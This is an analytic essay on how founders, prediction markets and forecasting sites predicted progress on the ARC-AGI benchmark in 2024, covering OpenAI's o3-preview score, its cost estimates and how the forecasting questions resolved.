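Knoop revised his forecast two or three weeks after the launch, when the record was 39%. He told Sequoia Capital that contestants were quite likely to reach 50% before the contest closed in November, but that he would be surprised if they reached 85%. He was right on both counts, as the best entry scored 55.5%. His reasoning was also sound. He thought that combining existing methods would get contestants about halfway, and that the rest would need new ideas. He doubted that the language models of the time would be more than a component of the final solution.

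Other commentators on the prize that summer were more cautious about dates. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, disagreed with the founders' claim that progress toward general intelligence had stalled, but he said he couldn't guarantee that larger models would develop the kind of insight the puzzles require. Mitchell left open how far contestants could get by adding computing power.

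The founders made their last forecasts before the o3 result in a public talk on 24 October, published as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). Chollet said he strongly believed that people would solve the test "within a few years" by using neural networks to guide a search through programs. Knoop again correctly expected no grand prize winner that year.

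By then they had new evidence from o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI had released in September. It scored 21%, about the same as an ordinary model from a competitor, and Knoop concluded that o1 could not beat the test. But he also showed an OpenAI chart on which o1's accuracy kept rising the longer it ran, and said the company's choice of how much time to allow was arbitrary. He noted that Greenblatt's results followed the same kind of curve, and that a large enough data centre could beat the test by generating more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

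Knoop had already described how a company might pass 85% by spending heavily. He dismissed this approach because it would be impractical and would not amount to general intelligence. That is a good reason to exclude such a system from the contest, but it doesn't affect whether somebody would build one. OpenAI did so within two months, at far lower cost than his calculation implied, because it had improved the model as well as increasing the amount of computing.

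Knoop also predicted in the talk that the solution would come from an outsider rather than a commercial laboratory training massive models. He believed that a model of 7 billion parameters and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could be enough. His prediction was wrong before the end of 2024 if the solution meant reaching 85% by any means, but it was still undecided at the end of 2025 if it meant winning the grand prize, because nobody had won.

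## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms, June to December 2024

Neither of the prize's founders put a probability on his forecasts, but users of three forecasting sites began giving probabilities in June 2024. Good Judgment Open started its question on 14 June, three days after the prize opened. Manifold users created several overlapping markets, as any user there can create a market, write its rules and later settle it. Metaculus opened one question in July and another in October.

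### The grand prize on Manifold

Jacob Pfau created one market on whether anyone would claim the grand prize in 2024 and another with a deadline at the end of 2025. For a "yes" in the second, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, Pfau required a score of at least 85% on the private set, and he promised to keep that bar even if the organisers changed theirs. On 16 December 2024, four days before OpenAI announced o3-preview's score, the price of "yes" was 49%. By then 202 people had traded a total of Ṁ370,000. (Ṁ stands for mana, Manifold's play currency, which nobody can exchange for cash.)

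Progress during the contest gave some support to a forecast of 50%. The best score rose by about 22 points in five months, to 55.5%, and at that pace an entry would have reached 85% after about seven more months of competition. The main reason to bet against success was that the remaining puzzles were probably harder than the ones contestants had already solved.

Traders also had to guess which puzzles would count. Pfau's rule set the required percentage but did not name a version of the test, and ARC Prize planned to launch ARC-AGI-2 alongside the 2025 contest. One trader called a switch to harder puzzles "really unfair" to people who had worked on solutions, unless the fine print had warned them. If a trader gave an open entry a 60% chance of reaching 85% on the old puzzles and a 20% chance on the new ones, and thought each set equally likely to count, she would value a "yes" share at 0.40.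 A good part of her uncertainty would be about the market's rules rather than AI.

The comments contain little detailed reasoning. When someone asked the user mckiev why 85% was realistic with the record at about 30%, mckiev replied "Vibes based for the most part", but added that the puzzles seemed easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and beating the test would bring status. These are sensible reasons to expect a solution eventually, but not to expect it in 2025 rather than 2027.

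A single trader could also hold the price in place for a while. One offered to buy Ṁ50,000 of "yes" at 75%, fifty times the Ṁ1,000 that Manifold gave new users. The price could not fall below 75% until others had staked about Ṁ16,700 on "no" against that offer, or the trader withdrew it. During that time, the price would have reflected one person's opinion and account size.

Manifold's staff ran a market called *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, which attracted only 22 traders and about Ṁ1,000. The table compares its prices with those of other Manifold markets on the same prize. All the prices are from the same day, which is unknown but was before the market on a 2024 win closed.

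| Grand prize claimed by | Staff market on the date | Separate yes-or-no markets |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 7% | 4% |
| End of 2025 | no separate price | 53% and 57% |
| End of 2026 | 58% | 68% and 78% |
| End of 2029 | 98% | 83% |

Prices in three markets on essentially the same event, a win by the end of 2026, ranged from 58% to 78%. If their rules agreed, a trader could have bought "yes" in the lowest-priced market for 0.58 and "no" in the highest-priced for 0.22, spending 0.80 for a guaranteed payout of 1.00. In busy markets, traders would have done this until the gap closed. Here it was hardly worth doing, because a modest purchase would have moved the price of the staff market, and the mana might have been tied up until the end of 2026.

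Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?*, one of the two markets for the end of 2025, was at first set to close on 31 December 2024, a year too soon. A trader noticed the mistake.

### Markets that admitted closed models

Pfau's markets were about the prize, so a score from a company's closed model could not settle them. Greenblatt created a Manifold market that allowed such models, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, with four deadlines from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. It had drawn 65 traders and Ṁ56,000 by June 2025.

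Greenblatt wrote unusually careful rules, which dated a solution from the first report of its method, even if the official submission came much later. He excluded systems whose results on the semi-private puzzles suggested heavy overfitting, meaning that they did well only on puzzles like those used to tune them. He also applied roughly the open leaderboard's limit of $10,000 a run, but warned that he did not know how to apply it to a private model with no published price. The market's answer for 2024 later depended on this cost limit.

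An 85% score in the prize contest would normally have counted toward Greenblatt's event too. That event was therefore easier to achieve than Pfau's, but harder than an 85% score with no cost limit.

Manifold's *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, a market with looser rules, had 54 traders and a volume of Ṁ24,000. Its title required a score above 50%, but its rules required at least 50%, in a public demonstration by GPT-4 or Claude Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Greenblatt then reported a score of exactly 50% with GPT-4o. One trader wrote that Greenblatt needed 1% more, and another replied that 50% was enough under the rules.

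The market's creator, Lonis, decided to wait for the open leaderboard, which then showed 42% for a version of Greenblatt's method. By this time the traders had a more basic disagreement about who or what had solved the puzzles.

The trader SashaPomirkovany argued that the market was about a language model, and its rules did not mention helper programs. He would have accepted grids rewritten as text, detailed instructions, or several attempts with the mistakes explained. But he said Greenblatt's program did much more, such as sorting puzzles by whether the output grid was the same size as the input. If the puzzles changed even slightly, say to heptagonal grids, a person would have to rewrite the program, so he thought the general intelligence in the system was Greenblatt's. Another trader, Sjeyua, answered that neither the script nor the model could have reached 50% alone, and suggested a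 partial settlement of about 75%, which Manifold allows.

Others wanted Lonis to cancel the market. Lonis had said earlier that systems like Greenblatt's would count, and changing course would have been unfair to the people who had traded on that statement. Lonis kept to that reading because the leaderboard accepted such hybrids.

"Yes" stood at 28% in one reading taken while the market was still open. That price could reflect a 28% chance of a qualifying score and certainty that Lonis would accept it, or a 40% chance of the score and a 70% chance that Lonis would accept it (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28). The price alone doesn't show how much of the doubt was about GPT-4's score and how much was about whether Lonis would accept it.

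Greenblatt had the same argument in June on the Effective Altruism Forum, under JWS's post *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (2024). JWS credited the result to a language model plus a good deal of human-written code and search. Greenblatt replied that people needed organisations and science to reach the moon, yet we still say that humans went there. He added that with a much weaker model, such as GPT-3, the score would fall almost to zero, because that model can barely write code.

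This shows that the model and the script were both necessary. No further experiment can determine which one solved the puzzles, so whoever writes a market's rules has to decide in advance what counts as a solution by an LLM. The creator of Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by an LLM?* allowed ordinary sampling, prompting and written reasoning before an answer, but ruled out substantial computation on top of the model's output, such as a tree search. Greenblatt's method would probably have been disqualified. This market stood at 41% on the same day as the prices in the table above.

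### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus opened the question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) on 24 July 2024. It covered scores on ARC-AGI by any AI system, and its title mentioned no cost limit or particular set of puzzles. Participants could choose dates as late as December 2199. The final community prediction, from only four people, had a median of 8 July 2026 and quartiles of 27 June 2025 and 5 March 2028.

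With only four forecasters, each has roughly a quarter of the weight, so a single optimist can determine the lower quartile and one new participant can shift the median by months. The dates also don't show how recently the four had considered the question. Someone who answered in July, when the record was about 40%, and never returned would still count in the December forecast.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) opened on 1 October, with a closing date of 1 January 2030. An early median from 11 forecasters was 13 July 2025, with quartiles of 5 February 2025 and 2 February 2026. These figures were recorded no later than 3 January 2025, so some of the 11 may already have known about o3-preview. When 19 people had forecast, the median was almost a year later, at 18 June 2026.

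The two Metaculus questions and Pfau's market can be compared by the probability each implied for the end of 2025. For Metaculus, this means assuming that the probability is spread evenly between consecutive published dates.

| Question | What had to reach 85% | Participants | Chance by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfau's market on Manifold, 16 December 2024 | An entry on the prize's private set | 202 | 49% |
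| July question on Metaculus, final forecast | Any AI system | 4 | about 37% |
| October question on Metaculus, early reading | Any AI system | 11 | about 71% |

Two questions with almost the same title on a single site gave chances 34 percentage points apart. The July figure also conflicts with Pfau's market, since a score of 85% by any system can't be less likely than a prize-winning one. The forecasters weren't necessarily irrational, because they were different people and may have answered months apart. But the choice of which number to quote changes the account of what forecasters expected in 2024.

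### The 2024 result and the forecast for the winning score

The contest closed in November, and ARC Prize (2024) announced the results in early December. The 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries. First prize, worth $25,000, went to a team called the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% on the private set. The second- and third-place teams both scored 40%. MindsAI had the best score, 55.5%, but kept its code private, so it could not win a prize. Nobody claimed the grand prize, which Chollet and colleagues put at $600,000.

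Manifold's prices of 4% and 7% for a 2024 win correctly pointed to no win, though that outcome was easy to predict by autumn. The prices may have been a little higher than traders believed, because pushing a price down from 4% means staking 0.96 for every 0.04 of profit and waiting for the market to settle, which few people bother to do for play money.

In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize winner* (2024), forecasters assigned probabilities to five ranges for the winning score in the 2024 contest. Forty-five people made 370 forecasts before the question closed on 11 November.

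| Accuracy of the first prize winner | Final forecast |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0% |
| From 40% to just under 55% (correct) | 2% |
| From 55% to just under 70% | 94% |
| From 70% to just under 85% | 3% |
| 85% or more | 1% |

Forecasters were almost certain of the wrong answer, probably because they looked at the top of the leaderboard, where MindsAI's 55.5% was half a point above the boundary, and assumed that the leading team would win. They had forecast the best score correctly, but the question was about the first prize winner, and the contest's rules required winners to publish their code.

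The final forecast had a Brier score of about 1.84. This common measure of forecasting error adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome across all the ranges, so 0 is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Someone with no knowledge of the subject who put 20% on each range would have scored 0.80. Good Judgment Open's own scoring also counts earlier forecasts, so the crowd's official score may well have been better.

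A forecaster who read the rules carefully could have done much better without knowing more about AI. MindsAI was giving up a $25,000 prize by keeping its method secret, which is not much for a team that thinks its method is valuable. A forecaster who saw a one-in-four chance of MindsAI keeping the method secret would have put about 25% on the correct range. Hardly anyone seems to have done so for long. On Good Judgment Open's ranking of accuracy relative to other forecasters, second to fifth place were ahead of the typical participant by only 0.03 to 0.04 points.

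The same forecasters were right to give a score of 85% or more a 1% chance. ARC Prize had reported the contest leader at 43% on 2 August, and by November a 30-point jump in the contest's last days was very unlikely.

When ARC Prize announced the results, it argued that five months of scrutiny without a solution, with $1 million on offer, was strong evidence that no solution existed yet. That inference is reasonable for people who wanted the money and could enter, but weak for a company such as OpenAI, whose closed models were not eligible and for which the prize was small. The unclaimed prize gave almost no information about what OpenAI's unreleased models could do.

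The open leaderboard seemed to support the organisers. Its best score was 53.6%, nearly the same as in the contest, although entrants could spend about a thousand times as much on computing. On 18 December, two days before OpenAI announced o3, ARC Prize still described general intelligence as unsolved and in need of new ideas. The two rankings showed no sign that week that closed models were about to pull ahead.

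### How a research paper reached the traders

The clearest case of traders responding to research came in November, when Akyürek and colleagues released *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*. They kept training a language model on each new puzzle during the test, much as MindsAI had done since 2023. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles. Combined with another team's program-writing method, it solved 61.9%, which the paper's summary described as equal to the average human score. Someone pasted the summary into the comments on Pfau's end-of-2025 market. One person who commented on the method also bought Ṁ50 of "yes" at 54%.

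Traders had good reason to buy because the paper explained a method similar to that of MindsAI, which had not published its code. This gave every other team a better starting point for 2025. ARC Prize evidently also thought the work was useful, since it gave the paper a second prize of $20,000.

The scores were less encouraging than they looked because they came from the public puzzles, which are easier than the ones that decide the prize. According to ARC Prize, a joint entry from MIT and Cornell scored 62.8% on the public set but only 47.5% on the semi-private set. H-ARC's average of 60.2% for people supports the comparison with human performance, but the scores were still 23 points below the prize threshold.

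The price was 49% on 16 December, so the paper produced no lasting rise above the 54% price of that purchase. A trade of Ṁ50 was also too small to matter in a market with a volume of Ṁ370,000. The comments show that some traders read the research within weeks, but the price isn't evidence that the rest agreed it was important.

### Real money, personal bets and thin participation

No real-money market on ARC-AGI from 2024 is on record. The earliest documented one is a contract on ARC-AGI-2 scores that the exchange Kalshi certified on 28 March 2025, according to the US futures regulator's register, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025). Kalshi was already interested in AI tests by the end of 2024. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists its contract on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, dated 19 December, one day before the o3 announcement. Real money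 later attracted more people, and a 2025 market on ARC-AGI-2 drew 326 traders and $135,000, according to the trade-tracking site Struct.

There is also no documented personal bet from 2024 with named parties, a stake and terms. The closest is a comment on Pfau's market in which one user told mckiev "i might take you up on the offer". The terms of the offer are unknown, and it may have been only a play-money order. On the Effective Altruism Forum, JWS answered Greenblatt with a list of things that language models would not do soon, such as controlling robots well in unfamiliar situations, but the list did not include a score on ARC.

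Traders bet mana, a play currency, so they lost no real money when they were wrong, and well-informed traders had little reason to spend days on the question. Someone at an AI company who knew of a much higher score would have risked their job by trading on it and could have earned only mana.

Few people took part. The three sites' questions on reaching 85%, on GPT-4 and Opus, and on the 2024 winning score drew at most about 400 people in total. More than three times as many teams entered the contest. Good Judgment Open's question had 45 forecasters, compared with an average of 187 for its older questions.

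More participants would have helped most with the Metaculus date forecasts, where four or eleven people are too few to average out individual quirks. They would have helped less with the forecast of the winning score, because its 45 forecasters had better-than-average records on the site and still put a 94% probability on the wrong range.

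## OpenAI's o3 result of December 2024 and how open questions were settled

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI ended a twelve-day series of announcements with a new model, o3. ARC Prize presented the model's ARC-AGI-1 scores at the event, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. o3's best score on the semi-private puzzles was 87.5%, about 34 points above the previous best on the open leaderboard and the first above the 85% threshold.

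OpenAI never released this version of o3, now known as o3-preview. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model with much lower scores. Forecasting questions resolved differently depending on whether their wording counted an unreleased and very expensive system as having "solved" the test.

### What ARC Prize tested

ARC Prize ran o3-preview on two sets of puzzles with two computing budgets that OpenAI chose. The budgets differed in the number of samples, which are complete attempts at reasoning through a puzzle. The table also gives the number of tokens used. A token is a unit of text that a model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one.

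| Puzzle set | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public evaluation, 400 puzzles | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public evaluation, 400 puzzles | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

On the semi-private puzzles, each sample took about 56,000 tokens with either budget, so the larger budget allowed more attempts, not longer ones. ARC Prize said the larger budget used about 172 times as much computing, which is close to the ratio of 1,024 samples to 6. This raised the score by 12 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling of computing.

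OpenAI has not explained how o3 got from 1,024 attempts to a final answer. In ARC Prize's report on the test, Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which ones looked promising. That would resemble the guided program search he had recommended, but with plain-language instructions in place of code. He pointed out that a computer can test code by running it on the example grids, but a model has to judge plain-language instructions and may judge them wrongly. Willison was no longer sure that o3 counted as a large language model. Traders had argued over the same question about Greenblatt's program in June.

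o3's score of 87.5% passed the threshold narrowly. With 100 puzzles, the standard error is about 3 points, so another 100 puzzles of the same difficulty could easily have produced a score of 84%. The result on the 400 public puzzles was further from the threshold, though those puzzles are easier. Forecasting questions normally depend on the reported score, so this uncertainty did not affect how anyone settled them.

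OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, and contest entrants use them too. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training to compare it with, which limits what can be inferred from the score about the model's general ability. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the score, since o3 did only 4 to 7 points worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones. For icecuber's hand-written program of 2020, the gap was 22 points.

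Even with 1,024 samples, the model failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find straightforward. Willison described one in which the solver draws lines between single blue squares and changes the color of every rectangle that a line crosses to blue.

### Three prices for the same runs

Since o3-preview was never for sale, every published cost is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by an assumed price. ARC Prize has changed that price twice. Its first figure, $6,677 for the smaller run on the public puzzles, works out to about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, an unusually expensive OpenAI model, which raised the assumed price tenfold. In December 2025 it adopted the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The table applies each price to the token counts.

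| Cost per puzzle | December 2024 | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 6 samples | $20 | $200 | $27 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples | $3,400 | $34,000 | $4,560 |
| Public, 6 samples | $17 | $167 | $22 |
| Public, 1,024 samples | $1,400 | $14,000 | $1,900 |

News outlets covered the March figures. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* noted that the winning run had disappeared from ARC Prize's leaderboard chart, which showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* called the results slightly less impressive than they had first looked. But the model's work on the test had not changed, and most of the increase in estimated cost disappeared when ARC Prize changed the price again.

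Some other published figures are also inaccurate. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million for the larger run on the public puzzles. That run used only 86 times as many tokens as the smaller one, so a better estimate at the same price per token is about $570,000. ARC Prize still lists the smaller public run at $66,772 in its table, apparently because it didn't update the March price in that row when it changed the others. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900.

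Whether 75.7% was a valid leaderboard score depends on which price is used. The run on the 100 semi-private puzzles cost about $2,000 at the first price and $2,700 at the latest, both well within the $10,000 limit. At the March price it cost about $20,000, twice the limit.

Human labour was cheaper by all of these estimates. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so the larger semi-private run cost at least several hundred times as much.

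### Why the grand prize went unclaimed

OpenAI had not entered the contest, which had closed in November. Its o3-preview model could not have qualified anyway, because it ran on OpenAI's own servers and its workings were secret. Also, ARC Prize had tested it on the semi-private puzzles, not the private ones.

The contest's computing budget alone would have ruled out o3-preview. Even the smaller run cost around 200 times the $10 or so allowed for a contest entry, and it fell more than nine points short of 85%.

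In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell also criticized the contest itself, arguing that the year's leading methods already went against the aim of solving new problems with few resources because they generated extra training data and many candidate answers. She called this "the bitter lesson of ARC", after computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay on the success of methods that rely on computation instead of built-in knowledge. By that standard, the grand prize rules worked as intended in excluding o3-preview, but they did not stop contestants from relying more heavily on computation.

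ARC Prize promised to keep the contest going until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%. It also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could now score 81% on the private puzzles, compared with 55.5% for the best single entry. Chollet took this and o3's score as signs that ARC-AGI-1 was nearly saturated.

### The released o3 and the first public model above 85%

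OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. It scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. At medium effort, the model returned no answer for seven of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked these as wrong. If all seven had been answered correctly, its score would have been 60% at most.

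At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard and warned against quoting it as a score. The answers o3 returned first tended to be correct, and the puzzles it didn't answer tended to be ones it had failed at weaker settings.

According to OpenAI, the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December: it could also read images, had been tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, though the model had probably seen some of them online. Because so much changed at once, the drop from 75.7% to 53% doesn't measure how much o3-preview had gained from the training puzzles.

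It took until December 2025 for a model that the public could use to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1. There are two candidates for the exact date:

- **4 December 2025.** Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan. A preview had scored 87.5% by 18 November, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). But Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, gave a score only for ARC-AGI-2, and a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a preview with Gemini 3 pricing as awaiting a new test after release.
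- **11 December 2025.** OpenAI released GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists verified scores of 86.2% for the Thinking version and 90.5% for the more expensive Pro version.

The second date is safer, because the scores are for the models OpenAI released that day. If the released Deep Think performed as well as its preview, Google was a week earlier. The best previous public models had come close, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 80%, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

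GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize, in a statement quoted by Willison, called this an efficiency gain of about 390 times in one year, based on a comparison with the 1,024-sample run at $4,560. The 6-sample run cost $27, a little over twice as much as GPT-5.2 Pro, and scored 15 points lower. Much of the 390-fold saving came from needing fewer attempts.

### How the forecasting questions came out

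Four groups of forecasters had made predictions that an 85% score might have settled.

| Question | What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, opened July 2024 | An AI scores 85% | Yes, on 20 December 2024 |
| Greenblatt's market on Manifold, option for the start of 2025 | 85% on the public set for roughly $10,000 | No |
| Metaculus, opened October 2024 | An AI system scores 85% | Still open in November 2025 |
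| Pfau's market on Manifold for the end of 2025 | An entry reaches 85% on the private set and claims the prize | Unaffected by o3-preview |

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was the simplest case. The title didn't require a cheap or publicly released system, and Metaculus resolved the question to the date of OpenAI's announcement. This date was six months earlier than the lower quartile of the four forecasters' predictions.

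The first option in Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* depended on how much o3's runs cost. The 1,024-sample run scored 91.5%, but at the initial price it cost about $570,000, far above Greenblatt's approximate limit of $10,000. The 6-sample run was within the limit but scored 82.8%, about nine puzzles short of 85%. One trader who sold "yes" shares after the announcement called the result "So close" and regretted trading before reading the fine print. About three months later, another trader was still asking Greenblatt to confirm that the answer was no.

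o3-preview came closer to meeting the cost limit than the cost of the larger run suggests. If the score rose by the same amount with every doubling of tokens between the two runs, reaching 85% would have taken about three times the tokens of the smaller run. That would have cost about $20,000 at the first price, or about twice the limit, though this is a rough estimate from two points. At the two later prices the cost would have been about $27,000 and $200,000, so "no" was the right answer whichever price Greenblatt used.

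Greenblatt's rules dated a solution from its first report, so a later price cut could in principle have made o3-preview's result affordable and raised the question of whether 2024 should count. But the price would have had to fall to about $1 per million tokens for the larger run to cost $10,000, and ARC Prize's latest estimate is still $80.

Traders on Manifold put the chance that someone would meet the conditions by the start of 2026 at 91% in June 2025 and 82% in October. GPT-5.2 Pro then came out three weeks before the deadline. It scored 90.5% on the semi-private puzzles, which are usually harder than the public ones, and running it on all 400 public puzzles at $11.64 each would cost about $4,700. Gemini 3 Deep Think would probably have failed on cost again, because at an estimated $44.26 per puzzle the full set would cost nearly $18,000.

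The second Metaculus question had a similar title but stayed open after o3-preview's score. Its median forecast kept moving later, from July 2025 in early January to June 2026 by November, according to Metaculus. Between those two months, a panel beside isinlor's old question showed 11 April 2026, with 18 forecasters. The expected wait was therefore about as long in November as in January, although AI systems had improved a great deal.

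Either o3-preview failed some condition that the title leaves out, such as a cost limit or a score on the private puzzles, or it met the conditions and nobody had settled the question yet. The forecasts suggest that participants believed the first explanation. In autumn 2025 the lower quartile was 2 December 2025, so they gave less than a 25% chance that a qualifying score already existed, ten months after o3-preview's widely reported 87.5%. But there were so few forecasters that some of the predictions may have been out of date.

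The remaining questions were about the contest and its prize. Pfau's market required a score on the private puzzles, which o3-preview never attempted. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2024) was about the first prize winner, whose score of 53.5% had been public for two weeks when OpenAI announced o3.

A market's title could still mislead readers in October 2025. Manifold then had a market called "AI solves the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) by 2028" at 25%, while the same page showed an 82% chance of an affordable 85% score within three months. Someone who saw only the 25% might have concluded that the test was still far out of reach.

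Knowing all four o3-preview scores in advance would not have been enough to forecast these questions well. Someone who had seen the scores on 1 December 2024 should have predicted "yes" on the July question and bet on "no" in Greenblatt's market, but would have had no direct reason to change a forecast about the grand prize. Most of the forecasting on ARC-AGI in 2024 was about questions that o3-preview did not answer, and only four people had forecast on the one question it settled as "yes".

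## How surprising the o3 result was when measured against the forecasts

Only four people had forecast on the one question that o3-preview settled as "yes", but others had made less precise predictions that its score helps to assess. The table compares these predictions with the result. Unless the forecaster named a different event, the predicted event is any AI system scoring 85%, which happened on 20 December 2024.

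| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | February 2020 | Not "fully solved" within ten years | 85% in under five years | At least five years too late, if 85% counts as solved |
| Straight line through the contest records | Early 2024 | 85% in late 2037 | 85% in December 2024 | About 13 years too late |
| Chollet | June 2024 | An LLM will probably not reach 80% by June 2025 | 87.5% after six months | Wrong, if o3 is an LLM |
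| Knoop | June 2024 | The test will take years to solve | 85% after six months | At least a year and a half too late |
| Knoop | June 2024 | No grand prize winner in 2024 | No winner | None |
| Patel's friends in the field | June 2024 | Companies will add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years | o1-preview after three months, o3 after six | None, though it came early in the period |
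| Greenblatt | June 2024 | 80% chance that next-generation models substantially advance the score | Up from 5% to 87.5% | None |
| Manifold market on GPT-4 and Claude Opus | 2024 | 28% chance that one of them reaches 50% in 2024 | o3 is neither model | o3 doesn't bear on it |
| Metaculus, July question | Final forecast | Median of 8 July 2026 | 20 December 2024 | About 18 months too late |
| Metaculus, October question | Early reading | Median of 13 July 2025 | Still open after o3 | About seven months too late by its title, but not settled |
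| Chollet | October 2024 | Solved "within a few years" by neural networks guiding a program search | 85% after two months | None if read literally, though much sooner than he implied |
| Knoop | October 2024 | An outsider will solve it, not a large commercial laboratory | OpenAI reached 85% | Wrong, unless solving it means winning the prize |
| Pfau's market on Manifold | 16 December 2024 | 49% chance of a grand prize winner by the end of 2025 | o3 was not eligible | o3 doesn't bear on it |

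None of these forecasts predicted the score earlier than it came. A single event settled them all, so their errors are not independent and are not strong evidence of a shared bias. If OpenAI had reached 85% in the summer of 2026, the Metaculus forecasters would have looked excellent and Knoop at least reasonable.

### The odds implied by the Metaculus forecast

The July Metaculus question is the only forecast that gives a range of dates for the event that happened, so it is the only one we can use to calculate how surprising the o3 result was. The result came 149 days after the question opened on 24 July 2024. The forecast's lower quartile was day 338, its median day 714 and its upper quartile day 1,320. The forecasters therefore gave less than a 25% chance to a result this early. We can't tell exactly how much less, because the quartiles don't show how the forecasters spread that 25% over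 the first 338 days.

If the chance of success is the same every month until somebody succeeds, a monthly chance of about 2.9% gives a 50% chance of success by day 714. Over the 4.9 months before the o3 announcement, it gives a 13% chance.

The second assumption is a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time. It measures how early a result is by ratios instead of days. The lower quartile is a little under half the median wait and the upper quartile a little under twice it, so a factor of about two separates each from the median. The o3 result came after only about a fifth of the median wait. In numbers:

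- The spread of the curve is (ln 1,320 − ln 338) ÷ (2 × 0.674) = 1.01.
- The result lies (ln 714 − ln 149) ÷ 1.01 = 1.55 standard deviations before the median.
- A bell curve has about 6% of its area beyond that point.

The two answers differ because a constant monthly chance allows success in the first weeks, while a log-normal curve makes very early success unlikely. The constant chance suits an outsider who thinks a company might announce a result at any time, and the log-normal curve suits someone who thinks researchers still have several things to work out.

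Events with a 6 to 13% chance are uncommon, but a good forecaster who answers many questions will see them happen regularly. Knoop's rule, "the longer it takes, the longer it takes", gives about the same probability. Applied in June 2024, when the test was 4.6 years old, it implied a 10% chance of a solution by 20 December. The rule uses only the test's age, so the Metaculus participants' knowledge of AI had not led them to give an early solution a much higher chance than this simple calculation did.

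These percentages are only illustrative. They are based on the views of four people, so one more participant could have changed them considerably. They are also based on the assumption that the four formed their views when the question opened. If all four had reconsidered on 1 December and kept the same dates, the chance for the remaining 19 days would have been only about 2%, assuming a constant monthly chance. That would not make them worse forecasters, because most events have a small chance of happening in any particular 19 days.

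### How people reacted

OpenAI presented the score as a surprise. Mark Chen, its senior vice-president of research, told viewers there was "one more surprise" before bringing on ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, according to Willison's live notes. In ARC Prize's report on the test, Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said all intuition about those capabilities would need updating.

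Two weeks earlier, when ARC Prize announced the contest results, Knoop had already written that progress toward general intelligence was no longer stalled. He called OpenAI's o1 the biggest leap in generalization by a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019. He had come to expect more from models that reason before answering, but he still thought the solution to ARC did not exist yet, and he did not expect such a model to pass 85% that month.

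Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that o3 was "far more unexpected than o1", because o1 had a long lead-up. Rumours about Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project, had circulated for some time, but he thought even people who took them seriously would not have expected this level of success. He was also impressed by o3's result on FrontierMath, a six-week-old set of very hard mathematics problems, where it raised the record from 2% to 25%. The mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that AI would not solve the hardest of these for at least several years. The jump on FrontierMath suggests that the surprise was not limited to ARC's puzzles.

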